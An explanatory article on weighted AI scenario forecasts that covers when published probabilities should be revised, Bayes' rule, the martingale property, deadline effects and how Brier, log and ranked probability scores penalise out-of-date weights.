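# Fixed and updated scenario probabilities in AI forecasting

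## What is a weighted AI scenario forecast, and what does it mean to fix the weights?

A weighted scenario forecast describes several ways the future could go and gives each one a probability. Forecasters use this format when an unknown, such as the pace of AI progress, matters so much that a single "most likely" path would mislead. An economist may not know whether the AI systems of 2030 will be useful assistants or will outdo people at most work, but she can still estimate economic growth in each case and how likely each case is.

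New evidence about AI arrives every month, while a report may come out once a year. The publisher has to choose whether to keep the published probabilities until the next edition or update them sooner, and readers have to decide how much to trust probabilities that have not been updated.

### Scenarios, weights and the weighted average

A *scenario* describes one possible future, and its *weight* is the probability the forecaster gives it. The scenarios must be mutually exclusive (no two can both come true) and exhaustive (at least one must come true), so that exactly one happens and the weights add up to 100%.

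Here is an invented example. In January 2026 a publisher gives slow AI progress by the end of 2030 a weight of 30%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. It expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year if progress is slow, 2.3% if it is moderate and 3.5% if it is rapid. The weighted forecast multiplies each growth rate by its weight and adds the results:

(0.30 × 1.8) + (0.50 × 2.3) + (0.20 × 3.5) = 0.54 + 1.15 + 0.70 = 2.39%

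If the publisher changes only its view of AI and revises the weights to 15%, 45% and 40%, the same three growth rates give a forecast of about 2.7%. Each percentage point of weight that moves from slow to rapid adds 0.017 percentage points to the forecast, because the two growth rates are 1.7 points apart. A point that moves from moderate to rapid adds 0.012. The effect of a revision therefore depends on both its size and the gap between the scenarios' growth rates. If growth were the same in all three scenarios, changing the weights would not change the forecast.

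The weights are useful for more than computing an average. A finance ministry projecting tax revenue may want the average, 2.39%. An agency that would have to retrain millions of workers if progress were rapid cares about the 20% probability of rapid progress, and a move to 40% would double the chance that it needs to retrain them.

In practice, scenarios can easily break the two conditions. Suppose that at the end of 2030 AI writes nearly all software, but household robots still can't handle dishes reliably. Part of that world fits "rapid" and part fits "slow", and a forecaster who counts it under both will assign more than 100% in total. Or suppose progress stops entirely, and the report has defined "slow" as slow but steady improvement. No scenario covers this case, so a forecaster whose three weights add up to 100% is claiming that it cannot happen. Forecasters deal with these problems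 through *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide which scenario counts as having happened. One workable rule is to choose the scenario whose description fits best, since this gives an answer even when no description fits exactly.

### A survey built this way

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used that rule in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

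The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
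- **Rapid.** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

An ability counts only if an AI system exercises it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best overall match, and the researchers checked that each person's three probabilities summed to one. Respondents also forecast economic outcomes both "unconditionally", accounting for all their uncertainty about AI, and assuming that a given scenario had come true.

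The weights in the table are group averages, and the growth figures are group medians for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) from 2025 to 2030.

| Group | Weight on slow | Weight on moderate | Weight on rapid | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid | Unconditional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
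| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Under the formula, the economists' weights and scenario forecasts combine to 2.47%, close to their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. The AI experts' combine to about 2.8%, well above the 2.5% they gave. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that any of them reasoned badly, because the formula must hold for a single forecaster's averages but not for the medians of a group. For the same reason, combining a group's scenario forecasts using its published weights may not reproduce its headline forecast exactly.

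The forecasts for each scenario differ more at longer horizons. For 2050, the median economist expects 55.0% of American adults to be in the labour force if AI progress by 2030 was rapid and 59.2% if it was slow. The unconditional forecast is 58.3%. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth after rapid progress, compared with 75% in the unconditional forecast.

These views come from people who were willing to spend a working day taking part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region, which changed the results little.

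### Disagreement about weights, disagreement about effects

Asking for weights and effects separately shows why two forecasters differ. The invented publisher, with its weights of 30/50/20, forecasts growth of 2.39%. One rival accepts all its growth figures but sets the weights at 15/45/40, and arrives at 2.7%. Another accepts the weights but thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 5.1%, and also arrives at 2.7%. The first rival expects faster AI progress, while the second expects rapid progress to raise growth more. Someone who saw only their headline forecasts would miss this disagreement.

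Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, so Karger and colleagues wanted to know which kind of disagreement dominates. Their method has three steps.

Respondents gave a low, middle and high figure (the low and high being the 10th and 90th percentiles) for both the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, and the researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. They then work out what each respondent must believe about slow and moderate progress taken together, since the unconditional distribution has to be a weighted mixture of the scenario distributions. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall, and 3.3% in a rapid scenario with a weight of 14%, must expect about 2.37% otherwise. Finally, the researchers pool all the distributions and split the total variance, a measure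 of spread, by source.

Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for 78.7% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, and their uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for another 4.9%. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, with 16.1% due to their different views of growth within the same scenario and 0.3% due to the different weights they give the scenarios. This suggests that economists disagree far more about how AI will affect the economy than about how capable AI will become.

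The 0.3% is small partly because the scenarios' growth rates are close together. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, but moving those 13 points from moderate to rapid progress raises expected growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. If they expected 15% annual growth under rapid progress, the same shift would raise the forecast by more than 1.5 points. Weights have little effect on an average when forecasters expect similar growth in both scenarios, so the finding does not show that weights are unimportant in general.

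The method can't fully separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Each scenario covers coding, research, creative work and robotics, so two people forecasting for the "rapid" scenario may imagine different AI capabilities. Their disagreement about AI is then counted as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions in much the same direction, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem, because disagreement over how to divide the weight between them is also counted as disagreement about effects. The economists did disagree about this (the middle half put between 16.8% and 60% on the slow scenario), but growth differs by only 0.6 points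 between the two scenarios, which is too little to overturn the result.

### Fixed and rolling deadlines

The economists' 14% has a *fixed deadline*, the end of 2030, no matter when someone reads it. A *rolling deadline* is a set length of time from the present. Karger and colleagues mention that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within the next five years. That meant by 2030 when he said it, but the same words repeated a year later would mean by 2031.

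An unchanged number therefore means different things under the two kinds of deadline. Suppose a forecaster publishes the same forecast in January 2026 and January 2029, a 20% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030. The second forecast leaves two years for progress instead of five, so it makes sense only if enough has happened in between to make up for the lost time. A 20% chance "within five years", published on the same two dates, is two different forecasts, one due at the start of 2031 and the other at the start of 2034. A forecaster can repeat it indefinitely without contradiction, but grading it requires knowing when each forecast was published and waiting for each to fall due.

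### Scenarios without probabilities

Many organisations publish AI scenarios without assigning them probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives no probabilities, citing uncertainty about where AI is heading. The experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress, and the paper treats as plausible everything from a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass humans.

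This reason is weak on its own. Probabilities express uncertainty, and the respondents in the economists' survey faced the same unknowns and still gave numbers. The OECD paper itself comes close to ranking its scenarios when it reports that the performance its experts expected for 2030 matched the two middle ones.

A better reason appears later in the paper, where Hobbs and colleagues note that their scenarios are not collectively exhaustive. For instance, progress might race ahead until 2027 and then stop. Weights on these scenarios would therefore have no reason to add up to 100%. The same goes for the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which warns that the future may contain elements of all five. These scenarios are tools for testing whether a policy would work in very different worlds, so they need to be demanding but not necessarily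 likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach to planners in general. They point out that defence ministries prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling its probability.

Nobody can score a set of scenarios that has no weights, because "plausible" is compatible with almost anything that happens, whereas a weight of 14% can turn out to have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the economists' survey, writes in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that it looks forward to finding out over time whose predictions were the most accurate. Unweighted scenarios don't allow that comparison, and they leave each reader to supply weights privately, where no one can check them.

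### Four ways to treat a published weight

Once weights are in print, the publisher has to do something with them, even if that is nothing. Economic forecasters such as Moody's Analytics and the fund manager Vanguard, which attach weights to AI scenarios, meet the question with every new edition. Suppose the invented publisher has its next edition due in January 2027, and that by July 2026 the evidence has convinced its own staff that 15/45/40 is right. What a reader finds in July depends on the house practice:

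| Practice | Weights in print in July (slow/moderate/rapid) | Weighted growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights until the scheduled date | 30/50/20 | 2.39% |
| Revise whenever evidence arrives | 15/45/40 | about 2.7% |
| Revise only part of the way (here, half) | 22.5/47.5/30 | about 2.55% |
| Keep the weights and rewrite the scenarios | 30/50/20, with new descriptions | about 2.7%, if the publisher also redoes the growth figures |

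A weight can be called a *fixed weight* if the publisher deliberately leaves it unchanged until a scheduled date that readers know in advance. Until then it remains the *standing forecast*, the latest published number and the one people keep quoting. A publisher who revises at any time has no such schedule. Sarma and colleagues recommend a middle option to decision-makers, which is to name in advance the events that will force a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

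Partial revision is harder for readers to recognise. A revision is partial when the published probability moves only part of the way to what the evidence warrants, and readers normally see only the published figure. Publishing 30% for rapid progress goes only halfway if the July evidence supported 40%, but it is a full revision if the evidence was shaky and supported only 30%.

Rewriting the scenarios can hide a change in the publisher's forecast. Suppose a publisher gave "rapid" a 20% chance and now thinks the same description deserves 40%. If it raises the bar for "rapid" so that the new description covers only half of that probability, the weight stays at 20%. If it raises the other bars to match, all three weights can stay the same, although its view of AI has changed a great deal. Descriptions do get replaced quickly in this field. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the British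 government had published only the year before. That set has no weights, so the update hides no change in them, but in a weighted report, comparing percentages across two editions is worthless without also comparing the definitions.

A fixed weight is also different from a *sticky* one, which moves less, or later, than the available evidence warrants. Fixing a weight is a policy choice, but a weight can be sticky under any policy, including one that allows daily revision. An unchanged number doesn't prove stickiness. Suppose a publisher gives rapid progress a 20% probability in January and again in July. The figure may have been wrong from the start because the publisher misread what people already knew in January. It may have been sound in January but out of date by July. Or nothing may have happened in between that should have changed the forecast, in which case 20% was still the right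 number.

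## When does a probability have to change?

A 20% weight on rapid progress may need to change after six months, depending on what happened and how likely those events were under each scenario. Bayes' rule uses both to update the weight.

### Bayes' rule

Take each scenario's old weight and multiply it by the *likelihood*, the probability that the scenario gave to what has now happened. Then divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new weights again add up to 100%:

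new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of old weight × likelihood over all scenarios)

Suppose an AI system completes a several-week software project on its own in spring 2026. In January, the invented publisher put the chance of this happening by June at 20% if progress was slow, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid.

| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
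| Slow | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 14.3% |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 47.6% |
| Rapid | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 38.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.42 | 100% |

The new weights of about 14/48/38 raise the growth forecast from 2.39% to about 2.7%. A scenario gains weight only if the result was more likely under that scenario than it was overall. The publisher's overall probability for the result was 0.42, and the likelihood under moderate progress was 0.4, so the weight on moderate progress hardly changes.

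Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would give the same new weights, and a result that had a 90% chance in all three scenarios would leave the weights at 30/50/20. Even a spectacular AI result is therefore no reason to revise the weights if people expected it even under slow progress.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of rapid against slow progress started at 20 to 30, and the result was four times as likely under rapid progress, so the odds became 80 to 30. Alan Turing used multipliers of this kind for codebreaking in the Second World War. Good (1979), who was Turing's statistical assistant, writes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing measured their logarithms in "decibans". A factor of four is about six decibans, and one deciban is, according to Good, about the smallest change in evidence that people can sense.

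The absence of a result is also evidence. The publisher's likelihoods imply that the chance of not seeing this result was 80%, 60% and 20% in the three scenarios, so a spring without it would have moved the weights to about 41/52/7.

### The average of tomorrow's probabilities

In January the publisher did not know which of these revisions it would make, but it did know how likely each one was. It saw a 42% chance that the weight on rapid progress would rise to 38.1% and a 58% chance that it would fall to 6.9%. The average is

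(0.42 × 38.1) + (0.58 × 6.9) = 16 + 4 = 20%

which is the weight it already had. The same thing happens whatever the likelihoods are. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*: the expected value of tomorrow's probability equals today's probability. The forum LessWrong's entry on *conservation of expected evidence* describes the balance in everyday terms, as a small chance of strong evidence one way against a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

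The proof takes one line. Let X equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let F(t) stand for everything the forecaster knows at time t. Her probability is the expected value of X given what she knows, p(t) = E[X | F(t)]. Then

E[p(t+1) | F(t)] = E[ E[X | F(t+1)] | F(t) ] = E[X | F(t)] = p(t)

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. If you average a better-informed guess over everything you might learn, you get back the guess you can make now. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from Bayes' rule. The name comes from the idea that merely thinking about results you might see tells you nothing new, so it should not change your mind.

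The property depends on the forecaster's own information. A publisher breaks the rule if it could have predicted its own next revision, but not if only a rival could have, for example by reading a paper the publisher missed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes breaking it in a 2023 essay on AI risk. He had published a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply a probability of about 8% once such systems arrive. He expected to be far more worried than that if he ever faced such a system, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

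Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), do not have this property. The publisher's 20% is −1.39 on that scale. The two possible revisions take it to −0.49 or −2.60, and their probability-weighted average is −1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 15%. The scale stretches the distance between small probabilities, so the fall to 6.9% pulls the average down by more than the rise pulls it up. A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, gives the general formula. For small revisions, a sound forecaster's log-odds drift downwards when the probability is below 50% and upwards when it is above. A test for drift should therefore use the probabilities themselves.

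### Time as evidence

When a forecast has a fixed deadline, time passing without the event is evidence, even if there is no other news. Suppose that AI could reach the "rapid" level on any day until the end of 2030, and that the *hazard* is constant, meaning that the chance of it happening in the next month, if it has not happened yet, is always the same. If the chance of reaching that level within five years is 20%, the chance of not reaching it is 80%. The chance of not reaching it in the first two and a half years is the square root of 0.8, or 89.4%. If those years pass without it, the probability of reaching it by the deadline falls from 20% to 10.6%.

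In January 2026, there is a 10.6% chance that rapid progress will arrive by the halfway point, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 89.4% chance that it won't, which would lower the probability to 10.6%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the January 2026 probability, as the martingale property requires.

| Years left | Probability left at a constant hazard | Chance per year implied by holding 20% |
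|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 20.0% |

A publisher that still prints 20% at the halfway point is claiming that the hazard is now twice the constant rate implied by the original 20%. It may have learned something that justifies this, or it may have expected from the start that rapid progress would come late, if at all. If it had placed only 2 of its 20 percentage points in the first half, the probability at the halfway point would be 18 out of 98, or 18.4%. Expecting late progress is reasonable for a technology in which each advance helps with the next, but the publisher has to state that expectation at the start. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether it expected a late arrival or has not reviewed its forecast.

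If the other two scenarios share the probability that rapid progress loses in proportion to their weights, the publisher's 30/50/20 becomes about 33.5/55.9/10.6 at the halfway point, and the growth forecast falls to 2.26%. The effect is smaller over one year. The surveyed economists gave rapid progress by the end of 2030 an average probability of 14%. If we date that estimate to January 2026, it would fall to about 11.4% by January 2027, assuming a constant hazard and no other news.

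With a rolling deadline, by contrast, a forecast of "20% within five years" stays correct for as long as the event has not happened, provided the hazard is constant and the forecaster knows what it is. If she is unsure of the hazard, she should lower her forecast as time passes without the event. Say she thinks it equally likely that the chance over any five years is zero or 40%, which averages 20%. After five years without the event, she should think zero more likely than 40%, and her forecast for the next five years should drop to 15%.

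Probabilities for the two kinds of deadline can even move in opposite directions. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine waiting for a bus at 11:30 p.m. in a foreign city. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running, and if they are, the bus is equally likely to come in any five-minute interval before midnight. If no bus has come by 11:55, the chance that it will come before midnight has dropped from 60% to 20%, while the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has doubled from 10% to 20%. For the same reason, a publisher can lower its probability of rapid progress by the end of 2030 and, on the same day, raise its probability of rapid progress in the coming year.

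### Small steps one way, rare jumps the other

Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows prediction markets, once noticed that a Metaculus forecast about a war was falling almost every day, and he found this suspicious. If a stock fell for twenty days in a row, someone would bet against it and end the slide. When a forecast falls steadily, the forecasters seem to be ignoring something obvious from its history.

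Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that this is too much to ask of a forecaster. The martingale property fixes the average of the possible revisions but not how often they go up or down, so frequent small moves one way can balance rare large moves the other way. Metodiev and colleagues give the example of a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias. After five heads in a row, the probability that it is biased is 84%. There is an 80% chance that the next toss is heads too, which would add 6 points, and a 20% chance that it is tails, which would subtract 24. The forecaster's next revision will probably be upward, but her current probability needs no correction.

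Lewis gives two common sources of this lopsidedness. One is a deadline question, where each quiet day lowers the probability slightly and the event would raise it to 100%. The other is a question where one outcome is already the favourite. In January 2022, Emmanuel Macron had about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who believed this should also have expected the next piece of news to favour him, since good news is more common if he goes on to win. If good news was twice as likely as bad, it might have raised the forecast to 63% and bad news might have lowered it to 54%, which keeps the expected forecast at 60%.

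Two recent papers still state the stricter version of the rule, that the direction of an update should not be predictable in advance. They are *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether reasoning entrenches language models' first opinions, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026). Their measurements are unaffected, because both studies test the average size of the update, which is what the property restricts. He, Shirado and colleagues rejected a version of their measure that used only the direction, partly because its results looked random.

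Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks an event is unlikely should mostly expect to find it less likely over time. He regards a steady rise in a low probability as a red flag. He gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that you will pass that spot without seeing a sign, and your estimate of the risk will rise to 10%.

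AI scenarios can have the same structure. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of happening under slow progress, 90% under moderate and 100% under rapid. Its overall chance is 89%, and if it happens, the publisher's weight on rapid progress would rise from 20% to about 22.5%. If it does not happen, that weight falls to zero. A publisher facing a series of such milestones could expect to raise a low weight several times in a row.

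Carlsmith explains that the chance of a probability ever growing to x times its present size is at most 1 in x, because otherwise the average of its possible future values would be higher than its present value. A publisher who gives a scenario a 20% probability should see at most a 50% chance of ever raising it to 40%, and at most a 25% chance of ever raising it to 80%.

Hindsight makes honest forecasts look worse than they were. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves a general form of the known result that, among cases where a hypothesis is true, its probability rises on average as data come in. If the invented world really is one of rapid progress, the publisher's weight will rise on average from 20% to about 32% once the spring result is known. If it is not, the weight will average 17%. So if progress is rapid, critics looking back from 2031 would see even a flawless forecaster as someone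 who kept revising upwards.

It also matters when a critic checks the probability. Pruss (2023) discusses a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek in which a cable installer will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with morning and afternoon equally likely. Soon after 8 there is certain to be a moment when he has not yet come and an afternoon visit has become more likely than 50%. But suppose the critic picks a time in advance, say 10 a.m., and the installer is equally likely to arrive at any minute. There is then a 75% chance that the probability of an afternoon visit will be 67%, and a 25% chance that he will already have come and it will be zero. The average of these is 50%, the same as the original probability.

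A single run of small moves in the same direction does not prove that a forecaster is updating badly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If his chance of lasting 100 days is 50%, a perfect forecaster raises her probability that he wins by between 0.35 and 0.7 percentage points after each day without a gaffe. In half of all such campaigns, her forecast rises every day until he wins.

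One reader of Lewis's essay accepted all this but argued that a steady drift should still make us somewhat more suspicious, because sluggish updating is common and sluggish forecasters are more likely than sound ones to produce such a drift. The reader guessed that drifts like those on Metaculus are about twice as likely from sluggish forecasters as from sound ones, but admitted making the number up. With that number, Bayes' rule says that seeing such a drift should raise the probability that a forecaster is sluggish from 50% to two-thirds.

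The objection is sound, since it doesn't assume that drift is irrational, but the factor of two cannot hold for every question. When a deadline approaches and nothing happens, the probability given by a forecaster who updates correctly will almost certainly fall, while that of a forecaster who updates too little will fall too slowly or stay flat. A steady fall is then slight evidence that the forecaster is updating well. A weight on rapid progress that rises in edition after edition is more suspicious, because a forecaster at 20% would usually have expected it to fall. The size of a revision is better evidence than its direction. If the publisher's own likelihoods imply a move from 20% to 38% and it publishes 25%, that single revision is enough to show that it moved too little. If the likelihoods are not public, readers can instead test for drift across many questions at once.

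### Why a weight stayed put

A scenario's probability may have stayed the same because no relevant evidence arrived. Plenty may have happened in AI that was about equally likely in every scenario. A probability is also more likely to stay nearly the same when it already rests on a lot of evidence. After five heads in a row, someone who had already seen a coin land evenly over 1,000 tosses would raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to only 50.2%, while someone who knew nothing about the coin and thought every bias equally likely would raise it to 86%. The entry *credal resilience*, in an online reference on effective altruism, uses "resilience" for this difference. When a forecast has a fixed deadline, a lack of news rarely justifies an unchanged probability, because less time remains. It does so only if the forecaster had expected little to happen so early.

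A probability may also stay the same because the evidence cancelled out. The spring result took the weights to 14/48/38. If a second result arrives in June with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the two results are independent within each scenario, their combined likelihood is 0.16 in all three and the weights return to 30/50/20. News can offset the passing of time in the same way. Under a constant hazard, to keep rapid progress at 20% at the halfway point, the publisher needs news that is about 2.1 times as likely if rapid progress will arrive by the deadline as if it won't.

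The probability may also have stayed the same because nobody checked it against new evidence. The staff may have been busy, or may have reread the old report and found it as convincing as before. Pooled forecasts can also lag behind the evidence, which Alexander suggested might explain the Metaculus slide. If many people forecast 80% and leave, and the evidence then points to 10%, the pooled forecast stays high until enough new forecasters bring it down.

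Readers who see only "20%" twice cannot tell why it stayed the same. A date of last review helps a little, because it shows that somebody checked. Readers also need a list of the evidence considered, with the likelihood the publisher gave each item under each scenario and the scenario weights after each item. In a quiet half-year, each item's likelihoods will be nearly equal across scenarios. If strong evidence cancelled out, they will differ widely, and the weights will move away from 30/50/20 and then return. For a fixed deadline, readers also need the January forecast broken down by year, so that they can see how much the probability should have fallen simply because time passed.

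A publisher could still write such a list afterwards to defend a number it never reconsidered. Publishing likelihoods in advance makes that harder. If the January report had said that a several-week software project by June was four times as likely under rapid progress as under slow, and twice as likely as under moderate, any reader could have updated 30/50/20 to 14/48/38 on the day the result appeared, even if the publisher's policy was to leave the original probabilities in print until the next edition.

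## How do scoring rules penalise an out-of-date weight?

A reader who updated 30/50/20 to 14/48/38 in the spring might ask how much worse the printed weights had become. A *scoring rule*, a formula that grades the stated probabilities against the outcome, measures this.

The most obvious rule gives a forecaster as many points as the probability she put on whatever happened, but this rewards exaggeration. In the fair-die example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone forecasting whether the die will land on six expects 0.72 points if she honestly says 17%, but 0.80 if she says 5%. A rule is *proper* if reporting her true belief always gives her the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the general theory in 2007. Under an improper rule, a forecaster might score badly only because she reported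 her true belief.

### Three scores for a set of scenarios

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score* in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. For each scenario, take the difference between its weight and what happened (1 if the scenario came true, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. If progress turns out to be rapid, the publisher's 30/50/20 scores

0.30² + 0.50² + (0.20 − 1)² = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.98

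A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Yes-or-no questions are scored under two conventions. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that collected over a million forecasts from volunteers in tournaments run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* counts only the "yes" side, which halves every score. The yes-or-no figures below use the halved scores.

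The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the weight on the scenario that came true, so a 30/50/20 forecast scores −ln 0.20 = 1.61 *nats* if progress is rapid. Lower scores are better here, but Metaculus omits the minus sign, so higher scores are better there.

The Brier and log scores don't depend on the order of the scenarios. Suppose one forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 20/60/20, another gives 60/20/20, and progress turns out to be rapid. Both get a Brier score of 1.04 and a log score of 1.61, although the first put most of her weight on the neighbouring scenario. The *ranked probability score*, which Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, accounts for order by summing the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. With three scenarios, these are the probability of slow progress and the probability of slow or moderate progress. The first forecaster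 gets 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and the second gets 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00.

This is how the old and new weights score:

| What happens | Probability, given the evidence | Brier, old / new | Log, old / new | Ranked, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14.3% | 0.78 / 1.11 | 1.20 / 1.95 | 0.53 / 0.88 |
| Moderate | 47.6% | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Rapid | 38.1% | 0.98 / 0.63 | 1.61 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.40 |
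| Expected score | | 0.666 / 0.608 | 1.115 / 0.999 | 0.416 / 0.358 |

The ranked score still treats the step from slow to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to rapid. If the scenarios come with numbers, a score can use the actual distances. *From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for time-series forecasts. Its score is the average distance between the scenarios and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the scenarios, with both averages using the published weights. If the economy grows by 3.5% a year, as the publisher expects under rapid progress, the old weights score 0.81 and the new ones 0.47.

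### The expected cost of keeping an old weight

Suppose the evidence supports a probability q for a scenario and the publisher prints p. The scenario comes true with probability q, which costs (1 − p)², and fails to with probability 1 − q, which costs p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The publisher controls only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. The Brier score summed over the scenarios is therefore strictly proper.

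The same line gives the price of an out-of-date weight. If a well-informed forecaster has moved from p₀ to pₜ, a publisher who keeps p₀ pays an expected (pₜ − p₀)² more on a yes-or-no question. With several scenarios, the cost is the sum of these squares:

(0.143 − 0.30)² + (0.476 − 0.50)² + (0.381 − 0.20)² = 0.025 + 0.001 + 0.033 = 0.058 (after rounding)

That is the gap between 0.666 and 0.608 in the table. In the ranked score the cost is 0.057.

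For the log score, the extra cost is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the old weights to the new. For each scenario, multiply the warranted probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the printed one, and add the results:

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The divergence is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum of qᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) is at most the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero because both sets of weights add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when p = q, so the log score is also strictly proper. In the running example, the three terms are −0.106, −0.023 and 0.245, which add up to 0.116 nats.

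Even the new weights have an expected Brier score of 0.608 and an expected log score of 0.999, because nobody yet knows which scenario will happen. The standard names for these expected scores are *Gini impurity* for the Brier score and *Shannon entropy* for the log score (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026, *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*). Most of a publisher's bad score may therefore come from uncertainty that no revision could have removed.

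On the narrower question of whether progress will be rapid, the penalty for keeping 20% is 0.033 rather than 0.058. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute reported average scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best language models on its ForecastBench leaderboard, a gap of 0.017. A forecaster whose probabilities were all as out of date as this one would score worse by about twice that gap.

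The table shows that the new weights score better only if progress is rapid, which has a probability of 38%, so a publisher who ignored the spring result will probably score better than one who revised. Revising still improves the score on average, because the gain if progress is rapid (0.35) is much larger than the loss if it is moderate (0.06).

### Small errors, large errors and unlikely scenarios

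The Brier penalty for an out-of-date weight is the square of the gap between the published weight and the updated one, so small gaps add very little. If the hazard is constant, the economists' average of 14% for rapid progress should fall to about 11.4% after a quiet year, and still publishing 14% adds a penalty of 0.0007. Revising halfway removes three quarters of the penalty, which in the running example falls from 0.058 to 0.015. Revising twice as far as the evidence warrants incurs the same penalty as not revising at all.

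Unlike the Brier score, the log score penalises an error of a given size more heavily when the out-of-date weight is very low. Suppose one publisher prints 41% when the evidence supports 50%, and another prints 1% when it supports 10%. Both are 9 points too low, and both receive a Brier penalty of 0.0081. The log penalty is 0.016 nats for the publisher at 41% and 0.144 for the one at 1%, almost nine times as much. If a publisher gives a scenario zero weight and it happens, the log penalty is infinite. Metaculus gives this sensitivity as its reason for preferring log scores, since one of its aims is to forecast unlikely but consequential events. If a publisher has a low weight on rapid progress, an overdue revision can look trivial under the Brier score and serious under the log score.

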